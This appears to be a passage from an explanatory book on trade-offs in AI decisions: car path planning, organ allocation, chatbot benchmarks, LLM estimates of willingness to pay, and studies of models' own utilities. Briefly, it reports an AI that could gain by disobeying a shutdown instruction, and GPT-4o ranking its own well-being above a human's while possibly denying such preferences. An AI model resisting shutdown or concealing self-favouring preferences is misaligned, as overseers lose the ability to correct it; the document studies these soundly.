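| Path | Collisions per billion | Average severity | Risk | Discomfort | Delay | Cost if *w* = 1 | Cost if *w* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 30 | 30.5 | 32 |
| Wait, then pass widely | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 17 | 23 |
| Pass at once | 20 | 0.4 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 13 | 37 |

With a weight of 1 the car passes at once, and with a weight of 4 it waits for a gap. Each weight implies an exchange rate between lives and time. At 1, one death per billion manoeuvres counts the same as one second of delay, so a death equals a billion seconds of delay, or about 32 years. At 4, it equals 127 years. If an hour of the passenger's time is worth $20, a life is worth $5.6 million at the lower weight and $22 million at the higher one. The US government's value of a statistical life, about $10 million, lies between them,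 so neither weight is outlandish. The car switches from passing to waiting when a life is valued at about $9 million.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices*, by the philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025), says that engineers set such weights by running test scenarios, and that nobody claims the results are a defensible judgment about who should bear how much risk. An engineer who doubles the weights on discomfort and delay to make the car drive better also halves the value of a life relative to comfort and time. The weights are also the same on every trip, so a second of delay counts as much when the passenger is sightseeing as when she is in labour.

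### A planner with stated ethical principles

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; journal version 2023) makes the ethical part of the cost function explicit. Its planner estimates the harm of a possible collision from the speeds and masses of the vehicles or people involved, the collision angle and the point of impact, using a formula fitted to US crash records. It ignores age and gender.

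The researchers also declined to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong injury, but they made a judgment anyway by choosing a scale that treats the two as equal. The scale is the probability that a crash causes a serious injury or worse, so any injury above that threshold counts the same as a death.

The planner scores a path's risks using four principles. It favors paths with a low average risk across all road users, small differences in risk between them, and the least severe worst possible injury, however unlikely that injury is. It also gives less weight to the risk to people who are responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule, but it never ignores that risk.

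Geisslinger and his co-authors tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They gave the principles equal weight but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. They compared the planner with a selfish one, which considers only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which ignores risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner put pedestrians and cyclists at much less risk than the selfish one did, and raised the risk to the car itself by a smaller amount. But the total harm to pedestrians and cyclists in the simulated accidents was about the same under both planners, which the researchers attributed partly to the small number of accidents.

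Equal weights can also favour a path that is worse for someone and better for nobody. Suppose one path gives a cyclist a risk of 3 and the car's passenger a risk of 1. The average is 2 and the difference is 2, for a total of 4. If another path raises the passenger's risk to 3 and leaves the cyclist's unchanged, the average is 3 and the difference is 0, for a total of 3. If the paths are otherwise alike, the planner takes the second one because its total is lower. Philosophers call this levelling down, and a planner that only added up everyone's risk would never do it.

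Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights as an example, not a recommendation. They think road users should agree on the real weights, which might differ between countries.

### Options that nothing beats

One safeguard is to discard any option if another is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The options that remain are called Pareto-optimal. This requires no weights, because it doesn't involve weighing a loss on one aim against a gain on another.

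Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, used the idea to compare rules for how far a donated liver should travel. Sharing livers widely gets more of them to the sickest patients and makes access more equal between regions, but longer journeys cost more and can damage the organ. The team simulated seven kinds of rule with US data on patients and donated livers from 2010 and 2011, running each version 20 times. One kind ranks most patients by a score:

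score = urgency − *λ* × distance

Here *λ* is an explicit exchange rate. If it is 0.01 points per mile, a patient 500 miles further away has to be five points sicker to come first. If it is zero, distance doesn't matter.

The researchers recorded deaths, transport distances and differences between regions for hundreds of versions. They then identified the versions that no other version beat on all three measures, and left policymakers to choose among them. The invented figures below show what such a choice involves.

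| Rule | Deaths a year | Average miles per liver |
|---|---|---|
| National sharing | 1,500 | 300 |
| Large districts | 1,550 | 200 |
| Large districts, badly drawn | 1,560 | 250 |
| Small districts | 1,640 | 150 |
| Local use | 1,700 | 100 |

Large districts beat the badly drawn ones on both counts, and no rule beats any of the other four on both. A policymaker who picks large districts accepts 50 more deaths a year than under national sharing to save 100 miles per liver, but refuses 150 more deaths to save another 100 miles. That choice implies an exchange rate between 0.5 and 1.5 deaths a year for each mile. Choosing from the list still implies an exchange rate, but policymakers can argue about deaths and miles instead of the size of *λ*.

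The list also includes small districts, which a weighted sum would never select. Small districts have a lower weighted sum than large ones only if a mile counts for more than 1.8 deaths, and a lower one than local use only if a mile counts for less than 1.2. No weight meets both conditions, although no other rule beats small districts on both deaths and miles.

Better predictions can help even before anyone decides how much of one aim to give up for another. Bertsimas and colleagues report that a new score for predicting which patients would soon die or become too ill for a transplant reduced deaths in simulation by 418 a year, under the districts then in use.

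Several of the same researchers later helped to set the weights now used to decide who gets a donated lung. In *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues simulated 10,000 sets of weights and used the results to train a fast model that predicted the outcomes of other sets. A committee could then look for the weights that led to the fewest deaths on the waiting list within a given transport distance, without making access less equal between blood types. Deaths fell steeply as the weight on ease of transport was reduced to about 10%. Reducing it further meant that lungs travelled further for little benefit.

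The committee chose 10%. It gave 25% each to how long patients would live without a transplant and how long with one, 20% to being a child, 15% to being biologically hard to match, and 5% to having donated an organ. The United States has used these weights since 9 March 2023. The team's simulations predicted 62 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, and an independent analysis predicted 87 fewer.

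A sharp bend like the one at 10% makes agreement easier, because people with quite different exchange rates can favour the same option. For example, large districts suit anyone whose rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 deaths per mile. But if the curve bends gradually, the point where the benefits seem to run out depends partly on the scale of the graph's axes.

The lung policy still ranks patients by a single score. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that this is typical, because a list of unbeaten options only postpones the weighing. To act, a system has to use implicit weights, pick arbitrarily or ask a person. For lungs, people chose the weights in advance, and they could see the likely results of each set.

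### 809 measures of a chatbot

Evaluators face the same problem when they judge how a chatbot affects its users, because it may be good at comforting people and bad at helping them learn. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, a 2026 project led from MIT, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues assembled 809 measures from 26 benchmarks. Each measure describes a behaviour and labels it desirable or undesirable. One desirable behaviour is guiding a student's reasoning towards an independent solution.

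The researchers simulated 48,540 conversations between users and ten models, or six per model for each measure. A language model judged whether the behaviour had occurred. In the cases that human experts reviewed, the majority of experts agreed with the model's judgment 83.3% of the time, compared with about half expected by chance.

The models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided undesirable ones in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skills, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. The evaluations used simulated conversations, so these percentages don't measure how much any real person learned or suffered.

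The ranking of the models changed with the benchmark, the age of the simulated users and the weights. Suppose one model shows 75% of desirable behaviours and avoids 50% of undesirable ones, while another scores 65% on both. The second has the higher average if the two scores count equally, but the first does if avoiding undesirable behaviour counts for less than 40% of the total.

Even equal weights don't give the two halves equal influence. The best and worst of the ten models were 38.6 points apart on avoiding undesirable behaviour but only 15.9 points apart on desirable behaviour. A simple average halves these gaps to 19.3 and about 8 points, so avoiding undesirable behaviour has more effect on the ranking. A plain average over measures also gives more weight to subjects with more measures. If a benchmark had 40 measures of creativity and ten of responses to a suicidal user, creativity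 would count four times as much.

A list of unbeaten models would avoid these weights but would probably exclude very few models. If results on different measures were independent and never tied, the chance that one of two models beats the other on all of *n* measures would be

2 × (1/2)^*n*

This chance is 50% for two measures, 3% for six, and about 1 in 34 million for 26, the number of benchmarks in the collection. Real results are correlated, which raises the chance, but a model still stays on the list if it does best on just one measure. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues instead publish the overall scores along with the measures and transcripts behind them, so a reader who rejects the weights can look at those directly.

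### Equal, or neither?

Sometimes two options are incommensurable, as leaving and staying may have been for Sartre's student. Wang argues that neither weighted sums nor lists of unbeaten options can identify such a case. A weighted sum, like any single utility function, gives each option one number, so it can't represent two options as unranked.

A list of unbeaten options fails for a different reason. It includes two options whenever each is better than the other on some count, whatever anyone thinks of the trade-off. A bowl of three apples and four oranges and a bowl of one apple and seven oranges both make the list, whether a shopper likes them equally, prefers one, or has no ranking of them. In Wang's most extreme example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake both make the list because each is better on one count.

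Looking for hesitation in an AI system doesn't help either. A system that gives two actions a 50% chance each may lack information or may rate them equally good. A chatbot can call a choice hard, but Wang regards this as predicting what people would say rather than weighing the options. That seems too dismissive if the purpose is to decide when to consult people, since an accurate prediction that they would be torn is a good reason to ask them. On a more practical level, Wang questions whether developers could collect the data to train a system to make such predictions.

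This matters most when no correct weights exist. Experts might all agree that efficiency and fairness both count and that no exact ratio between them is right. A system with an exact ratio would then settle choices that the experts consider open. Ordinary software has always had this limitation, as Wang acknowledges, but AI agents make more kinds of decisions with less supervision.

Wang also sketches a design that could record "neither". It adapts a model by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which two options are incommensurable if it is permissible to prefer either one. The AI system contains a jury of reward models, each with slightly different weights. If every reward model scores the same option higher, the system prefers that option. If each one scores the options equally, the system is indifferent. If they disagree, the system records that it has no ranking.

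As a test, two jurors can rank the three paths past the cyclist, one using a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 4. Both rank waiting for a gap above staying behind, but they disagree about passing at once. They still disagree if the wait is a second shorter, so by the small-improvement test, waiting for a gap and passing at once are not equal. But if the wait is a second shorter and the ride is one point less comfortable, both jurors give the new path the same cost as the old one, and the system records the two paths as equal.

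The jury can therefore tell options that are equally good from options that can't be ranked. Wang says no AI agent designed as an optimiser can identify hard choices, but each juror is an ordinary optimiser. The limitation comes from using only one set of weights, or none.

The jury's votes don't show why its members disagree. Designers who believed in a correct weight but didn't know it might build the same jury. Wang answers that methods for handling uncertainty presuppose a correct weight, while the jury method presupposes that none exists. But that is a difference in what the designers believe, and it doesn't have to affect the numbers. The designers also decide which choices count as hard. If they allowed only weights from 2 to 4, the jurors would all choose to wait for the gap.

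Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show how a system could learn a set of utilities from someone's choices instead. They simulated a person with two utility functions who could keep both options when each option scored higher on one of the functions. The person chose an option with utilities of (9.47, 3.05) over one with (7.25, 1.79), but kept both options when the second had utilities of (9.1, 8.88).

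From 100 such choices, the method recovered both functions, apart from changes of scale that would not affect any choice. It also estimated the uncertainty in each function. These estimates offer a way to distinguish ignorance from the lack of a ranking, because more data should narrow the uncertainty around each function without merging the two. The test was easy because the simulated person kept both options only when the two functions disagreed. A real person might also keep both because she was tired or couldn't tell them apart.

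### Training data that force a choice

Developers rarely collect data of this kind. To train a chatbot on human preferences, they usually show annotators two answers and ask which is better, then fit a reward model to the choices. The annotators can't say they have no ranking. Benavoli and his co-authors conclude that "the current AI-alignment procedure is flawed from the start".

Suppose an annotator compares two answers to a frightened patient. Answer A scores 8 for frankness and 3 for kindness, and answer B scores 4 and 7. She has to choose one but has no settled view of how the two qualities trade off, so the weight she gives frankness varies around 50% from day to day. She picks each answer half the time, and the reward model learns to score them equally.

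Suppose answer A gains a useful fact that raises its frankness to 8.2. If the weight the annotator gives frankness has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, she will pick A about 55% of the time. The reward model then scores A slightly above B, and a chatbot that maximises the score will choose A every time, even though the annotator never had that preference and it arose only because she was required to choose.

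Wang makes a similar point about a traveller who picks Lisbon over Barcelona. The record of the choice doesn't show whether the traveller preferred Lisbon from the start, picked it arbitrarily, or came to prefer it after much thought.

Forced choices can also make a consistent person look erratic. Benavoli and colleagues study an assistant that can carry out a plan, do nothing, or ask a person to approve or stop the plan. If the assistant is certain of what the person wants and has seen her reverse her choices, it has no reason to ask, because asking only gives her a chance to make a mistake. In 1,000 simulations, an assistant that kept only its best guess about her utilities never asked, while versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues also prove that if a rational person can report that two options are incomparable, asking her is at least as good as any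 other action.

This is a good argument for letting annotators decline to choose, but a single button for declining would combine several kinds of answer. Wang doubts that most people could reliably tell incommensurable options from equal ones or from ones they know too little about. Annotators may not need to understand incommensurability, however, because developers could give the small-improvement test to anyone who declines to choose, as long as the improvement was large enough to notice.

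### When the system has to act

Designers who don't want a single number have several alternatives, and each has a cost once the system has to do something.

Designers can keep the reward as a vector, with one entry for each aim. A car's record would then list risk, discomfort and delay separately, and the car's owner could change the weights later without collecting new data. But the vector alone doesn't determine which path the car should take. The assistant that Benavoli and his co-authors describe takes no action when its options are incomparable. That may be safe for an assistant that gives refunds, but a moving car would keep going while its system did nothing.

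Another approach is to set hard limits, as in the constrained problems that engineers solve by adding a penalty for each breach. *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation* (Lin, 2025) proposes giving livers to the patients who would benefit most, unless that means passing over someone at high risk of dying soon for a small or uncertain gain. The exchange rate then matters only among choices that respect the limit. The drawback is that two patients with almost the same risk of dying get different protection if the threshold falls between them.

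Geisslinger's planner has a maximum acceptable risk, which can forbid passing a cyclist as long as the car can stay behind. If every path exceeds that maximum, the planner ignores comfort and progress and minimises risk alone. A hard limit needs a fallback for when no option meets it, and the fallback needs its own way of comparing bad options.

Strict priority puts one aim ahead of another, however much of the second must be given up. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* describes a proposal by the medical ethicist Robert Veatch to rank principles of justice above the total benefit of transplants. Benavoli and his co-authors apply the idea to an AI system that must shut down when told to. Suppose obeying is worth 100 points and each finished task is worth 1. With 101 tasks left, the system would score more by disobeying. Raising the reward for obeying only increases the number of tasks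 needed to outweigh it, so they give shutdown a separate utility that always comes first. The system compares tasks only between options that follow the shutdown instruction equally well.

This works best for a clear instruction that the system either obeys or doesn't. They point out that a strict rule against killing could prevent a robot from driving at all, because every trip carries some chance of a fatal accident. The same problem could arise with shutdown if ordinary actions had a tiny chance of interfering with the off switch.

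A set of utilities avoids both false precision and strict priority, but sometimes it doesn't narrow the choice to one option. For those cases, Wang discusses having the system ask a person, pick at random, or revise its own aims until it has a preference, as people sometimes do when they think through a hard choice. Wang knows of no technology that would let an AI system revise its aims as people do, and warns that a system able to change its aims might change them for the worse.

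Whether a system should ask a person or pick an option itself depends largely on how much time there is. A car faces too many hard choices to refer each one to a passenger, and trying to do so would be dangerous. Picking at random is fine for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, but few families would accept it as the reason a relative didn't get a liver. For fast decisions, designers can do what the lung committee did, which is to find the cases where reasonable weights lead to different choices and have people settle them before the system is used.

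If the daughter can't say whether the watch should go to her brother or into her father's grave, the household agent has time to leave it in the drawer and ask again before the funeral. If she still can't say, the agent could toss a coin, but it shouldn't record the result as her preference.

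## Asking a language model what a person would pay

The household agent can ask the daughter about her father's watch, but it can't interrupt her over every choice it makes for her. Suppose she asks it for a short flight to the funeral that isn't too expensive. To rank the flights, the agent needs a dollar value for an hour of her time, which she hasn't given it.

Many systems now have a language model supply that number. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) describes several. In one, LILO, a model reads a person's description of what they want and scores or compares some options. A statistical program then fits a utility function to the answers and searches for the option with the highest utility. This assumes that one utility function can roughly reproduce the model's answers, and Ford and colleagues tested whether it can.

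### What a description contains

People rarely give an agent a utility function, or even a budget. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, point out that a useful request describes the shopper, for instance as a consultant who takes long flights and wants reliable headphones. In their experiment, one model shopped for headphones on behalf of such a person. A second model read only the conversation with the seller and estimated the most the shopper would pay. The researchers had written each description to suggest a figure between $50 and $500, and the estimates rose by about a dollar for each dollar increase in that figure. When the agent had an exact budget and instructions to keep it secret, the estimates rose by only 21 cents for each dollar increase in the budget.

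A seller could use such estimates to charge each customer the most they would pay. But the experiment involved no real shoppers, so it shows only that the models' estimates matched the researchers' expectations of what such a consultant would pay, and a real consultant may pay a different amount.

People also find it hard to describe their preferences. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of gambles and then write instructions for an AI agent. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 71% of their choices in a new set when given the instructions, and 74% when given their earlier choices instead. Two earlier choices were enough to match the instructions. When an AI wrote the instructions in the participants' place, the predictions were about as good as those from choices. The preferences could therefore be put into words, but most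 participants didn't describe them well enough.

### Two questions about the same flights

Ford and colleagues asked models two kinds of questions. An item question asks for the most the user would pay for something, such as a particular flight. A pair question describes two offers with their prices and asks how much the second price would have to change for the user to like both offers equally. The answer is positive if the second offer could cost more and negative if it would have to cost less.

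Let *U*(*x*) be the value of flight *x* to the user in dollars, compared with buying nothing. Ford and colleagues assume that buying it at price *p* is worth *U*(*x*) − *p*, so every dollar spent counts the same. The most the user would pay is the price *v* at which buying is no better than not buying:

*U*(*x*) − *v* = 0, so *v* = *U*(*x*)

Now take flight *x* at price *p* and flight *y* at price *q*, and let *r* be the change in the second price that makes them equally good:

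*U*(*y*) − (*q* + *r*) = *U*(*x*) − *p*

*r* = [*U*(*y*) − *q*] − [*U*(*x*) − *p*]

The answers to two item questions supply everything on the right, so together they predict the answer to the pair question. The model's answers only have to be consistent with each other. The flights can have any values, and the model need not follow any rule about speed or comfort.

Suppose a slow flight costs $220 and a fast one $360. The model estimates that the daughter would pay at most $300 for the slow flight and $420 for the fast one. The slow flight leaves her $80 better off and the fast one $60, so the agent books the slow flight. But when the agent asks the pair question, the model estimates that the fast flight could cost $30 more before she liked the two equally, which means the agent should book the fast flight. The answers to the item questions imply that the time saved is worth $120 to her,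 while the answer to the pair question implies $170, though either figure would be plausible on its own.

### Six models and 300 questions

The researchers wrote descriptions of 19 flights, 21 apartments and three hotel rooms, along with three short statements of what a user wants in each category. One flight statement begins, "Keeping the trip short is my main priority." They used these to make 240 pair questions and 60 item questions. In July 2026 they put each question to six models 15 times, each time in a new conversation. Averaging the 15 answers reduces random variation but does not remove any consistent disagreement between questions.

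For each model and statement, the researchers found the dollar values that best fit all the average answers, then checked whether the remaining error was larger than random variation would produce. Every model's error was larger than this for at least one of the nine statements. Five models had too large an error for all nine, and Qwen did for four.

The table gives the typical remaining error as a share of the average price. The last two columns cover 48 comparisons of a pair question with two item questions. The researchers counted opposite choices only when both results were unlikely to be due to chance.

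| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Methods disagreed | Opposite choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
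| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

If the two methods really agreed, about 5% of comparisons would show a disagreement by chance. The actual rates ran from 41.7% to 87.5%.

Qwen's low rate doesn't mean it was the most consistent model. For the apartment hunter who cared most about rent, chance could explain Qwen's typical error of $67 a month but not Claude's error of $28. Qwen's answers evidently varied so much from run to run that a steady disagreement was harder to detect.

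The hotel errors look far worse than the others partly because of the design. For each flight statement, the researchers could adjust 19 values to fit 38 average answers. For each hotel statement, they could adjust only three values to fit 23 answers, so they had less flexibility to fit inconsistent answers.

Large errors also led to few opposite choices. Of the 19 opposite choices across all the models, 12 were between flights, six between apartments and one between hotels. The hotel offers differed by hundreds of dollars or by more than two stars, which is probably why an error of $100 rarely changed the choice. A smaller error could change an agent's choice between two similar flights.

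### A consistent order with inconsistent amounts

A model can rank options consistently and still give amounts that no utility function fits. Suppose its answers put offer B $10 above A, C $10 above B, and C $50 above A. These answers consistently rank C first and A last, but the two steps from A to C add up to $20, while the direct comparison gives $50.

An agent that only has to pick one of the three can safely pick C. But if switching from A to C carries a $30 fee, the fee is worth paying according to the direct answer but not according to the sum of the steps. An agent that trusted every answer could become a money pump. It could pay $50 to move from A to C, accept $10 to move to B and another $10 to move back to A, and end up where it began with $30 less. One utility function fits all the pair answers only if the amounts around every such loop add up to zero.

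Ford and colleagues tested this by comparing direct answers with sums over two steps. Depending on the model, the amounts disagreed in 6.2% to 68.8% of 96 comparisons, but the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers in at most four. In a smaller test, they took only four changes, such as a longer flight, and split each into more and more steps. With GPT-OSS, the average gap between the sum and the direct answer grew from 8% of the price at two steps to 36% at 16. The gap also grew between two and 16 steps for the other five models.

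### Which answer is right?

The researchers collected no data from people, so they can't say which of two conflicting answers is closer to what a user wants. They also used only one wording for each kind of question, and other wordings might increase or reduce the disagreement. People's answers depend on the question too. For example, they may choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Ford and colleagues suggest asking people the same questions to find out whether the models are less consistent than the users they stand in for.

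In *Using LLMs for Market Research*, Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025) worried that a model asked what people would pay for a product may just repeat typical list prices, which suggests one reason to distrust item questions. They also found that asking for the dollar value of a product's features worked less well than having the model choose between products and calculating the value from its choices. If a model repeats list prices for flights, an item question could return the usual fare, whatever the daughter thinks of the flight.

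### Comparing models with people

The values that researchers infer from a model's choices can also be far from people's. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had three models choose between hotel rooms for a user and compared the implied values with those from a study of hotel guests in Hong Kong. The guests valued a harbour view at 771 Hong Kong dollars a night and access to the hotel's club at 437. The models' choices implied values of 116 to 511 for the view and 849 to 1,874 for the club. The prompt described the club's breakfasts and cocktails in detail, and cutting that description roughly halved the club's implied value. A hotel could exploit this by writing more about whatever it wants to sell.

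When the user was a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices implied a value of 92,562 Hong Kong dollars (about 12,000 US dollars) a night for the club. The calculation divides the effect of a feature on the model's choices by the effect of price, so it gives very large values when price has little effect, as would be expected when the company is paying. Powdthavee's figures for friendship have the same weakness because they divide by the effect of income.

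*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) compared the payments that six models would accept for an inconvenience to the user, such as a long wait. Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek accepted modest sums, while Claude and GPT-4o required considerably more for the same inconveniences. Most models also rejected or undervalued some offers of money that involved no inconvenience, often explaining that the offer seemed suspicious.

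Newer models can give consistent answers that are still far from people's. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) used a survey about a tax for cleaner rivers and lakes, similar to the one about escort ships in Alaska. They asked six models to advise a household on how to vote. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes every time for a household earning $75,000, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years. But when they asked it for the highest tax a household with a higher income should accept, its typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650.

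Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every consistency test the researchers could score. Their support fell as the tax rose, and they valued a larger improvement at least as highly as a smaller one it contained. But their values averaged about four and six times, respectively, those of the original survey's respondents. Alexander and Kling write that "Consistency is not accuracy." A model could pass by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income, regardless of what the policy would do.

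The best evidence in the models' favour concerns more personal matters than hotel rooms. For *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) wrote life stories covering family, friends, work, income and age at death, and asked 2,907 Americans and GPT-5.4 which of two lives they would prefer. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person about 66% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 61% of the time. The researchers also estimated how much income each of the other features was worth, and the model's values closely tracked the human ones. They ran the test before publishing the human results, so the model can't have copied those results.

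This is good evidence that a model can estimate what Americans value on average, even when the goods include relationships. But an agent works for one person, and people disagreed about these lives. After allowing for careless or random answers, the researchers estimated that on average a fifth of people preferred the less popular story. Giving GPT-5.4 a respondent's age, sex, family situation and answers to eight questions about attitudes to things like work and risk didn't meaningfully improve its results.

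Other kinds of personal information may help more. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) reports that rich context beyond demographics made models significantly more accurate at predicting the payment people would accept to give up various goods, though accuracy still varied between goods and between groups of people. In an April 2026 revision of their study, Brand and colleagues report that training a model on survey data brought its values closer to people's for new features of the same kind of product, but not for new kinds of product. They also now say that estimates from models without this training are often inaccurate and sometimes have the wrong sign, so that a feature people would pay for appears to lower a product's value.

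### A dollar value for the watch

The goods in Ford and colleagues' audit all had listed prices, and the method assumes that some finite payment can always make up for getting one good instead of another. The prompts required a single dollar amount, and all but one of the 27,000 answers contained one. The agent might ask a model how much cheaper a dealer's identical watch would have to be for the daughter to take it instead of her father's. The model would probably give a figure even if she would never agree to the swap, so the figure would be no evidence that she has an exchange rate between her father's watch and money.

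If a language model gave inconsistent answers about what a person would pay, that wouldn't show that she has no stable price, since the inconsistency could come entirely from the model.

For the flight, the agent could ask a model both kinds of question and consult the daughter only when the answers favour different flights. This check would work poorly for the watch, because a model that valued it as a used watch of a certain make and age could answer every question consistently, and the agent could still sell it for 400 dollars.

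## Measuring what language models themselves prefer

Ford and colleagues found that language models give inconsistent dollar values when they estimate what a user would pay. Researchers have also asked models which outcomes they would prefer themselves, and those answers are much more orderly. These answers matter to the daughter because, if the household agent prefers some relatives or jobs to others, this might affect what it does in the house.

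In this research, a preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another. A model can have preferences in that sense whether or not it feels anything.

### From single letters to a utility function

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues drew up 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", requiring it to answer A or B. They asked each question ten times with the two events in each order and recorded how often the model chose each event.

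The 500 events form 124,750 pairs, but the researchers asked about only 8,965. They began with random pairs, then concentrated on events that seemed close in utility and that they had compared less often. They fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each event an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², as if the event's utility varied a little each time someone asked:

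probability of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ)/√(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If two events differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose the better one about 84% of the time, because Φ(1) ≈ 0.84.

The researchers then tested the fitted utilities on pairs they had left out. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the utilities predicted the preferred event in 92.0% of them, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Across models, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Circular preferences fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility.

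So the answers aren't random, but this doesn't explain why they are ranked as they are. A program that always picked the longer description would also have no circular preferences and would be easy to predict. Similarly, a model might be estimating which news most people would welcome.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have values "in a meaningful sense". They asked models open questions as well as A-or-B ones, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. On the open questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The ranking therefore isn't just a product of the A-or-B format, although the choices were hypothetical in both formats.

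### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

To compare lives, the researchers asked about numbers of people from different countries being saved from terminal illness. They fitted a curve for each country, where *N* is the number of people saved:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

They then found the numbers at which two countries' curves gave the same utility. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. Its answers also ranked lives in Pakistan above those in China, and those in China above those in the United States. In a comparison of quality-adjusted life years for particular individuals, its answers ranked GPT-4o's own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

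These exchange rates can be large even when the underlying preference is mild. Suppose Japan and the United States have the same *a*, and their values of *b* differ by *d*. One Japanese life then equals *N* American lives when *a* ln *N* = *d*, so

*N* = e^(*d*/*a*)

Suppose *d* is 0.46 and each outcome has a variance of 0.5. The model would then choose to save one Japanese person over one American Φ(0.46), or 68%, of the time. If *a* is 1, the exchange rate is 1.6 American lives for one Japanese life. If *a* is 0.2, the rate is 10, even though the model would still choose the one Japanese person over the one American 68% of the time.

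So a ratio of ten may mean that a model strongly favours one nationality, or that its answers barely depend on how many people are saved. The shoppers who offered about as much for 2,000 birds as for 200,000 would produce extreme exchange rates for the second reason. Mazeika has defended the curves on the grounds that they fit the utilities very well and that the team left out cases where they didn't, although a nearly flat curve can also fit well.

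The ratio predicts that GPT-4o will be evenly split between saving ten Americans and saving one Japanese person when it answers this kind of question, which is easy to check. Saying that GPT-4o would trade ten lives for one is a much broader claim. One critic noted that people might take it to mean that GPT-4o would sacrifice nearly ten Americans for one Japanese person in military advice, apply a multiplier of ten when comparing charities, or tolerate ten times as many workplace deaths if the workers were American. Researchers could test each of these in a simulation, but the paper didn't.

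### The same choice in different words

Another critic reran the published code and came to suspect that the models were comparing two pieces of news rather than deciding which of two things would happen. In one test, GPT-4o-mini often chose to receive $30 rather than have a stranger's life saved, and its explanation didn't mention that the stranger would die.

The difference matters because news about a person also carries information about the world. If an American has been cured of malaria, an American had malaria, which is rare and might mean an outbreak. Someone could therefore be happier to hear about a cure in Nigeria without thinking Nigerian lives are worth more.

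The critic rewrote the options so that each one stated who would be saved and who would die. With this wording, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions, though the ratios still weren't exactly one to one. The critic also found that GPT-4o-mini valued life years for "you" far more than for "you" described as an AI assistant. The model's apparent selfishness may partly come from reading "you" as a person.

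Mazeika replied that the questions were meant to be about the states of the world that the news implied, so wording that implied different states could well produce different utilities. Unlike malaria, terminal illness occurs everywhere, so a cure implies little else about a country. Mazeika also couldn't reproduce the choice of $30 and said that sums of money ranked near the bottom in the full experiment.

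In the paper's own robustness checks, GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, several phrasings of the question and different labels for the options, and they stayed stable when the questions came in the middle of long software tasks. This is good evidence for the overall ranking but weaker evidence for the exchange rates, because a correlation across many outcomes can stay high even when the ratio between two nationalities changes a lot.

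Mazeika agreed that the models have no single utility function, and reported that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one. The ratio of ten therefore describes GPT-4o's immediate answers to one wording of the question. Mazeika still thought such answers were worth studying, because someone who said they hated a country's people would worry most of us, even if they had never harmed any of those people.

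The ranking of the groups has changed less than the ratios. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about a 2026 experiment, reports that newer models still valued people from sub-Saharan African countries much more than people from Western European ones, and atheists and Muslims much more than Christians.

### Models that would rather not choose

When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often answered A whichever option came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a model's word probabilities can be read as stable preferences only if two labels for the same option get the same utility, which isn't the case when a model habitually answers A.

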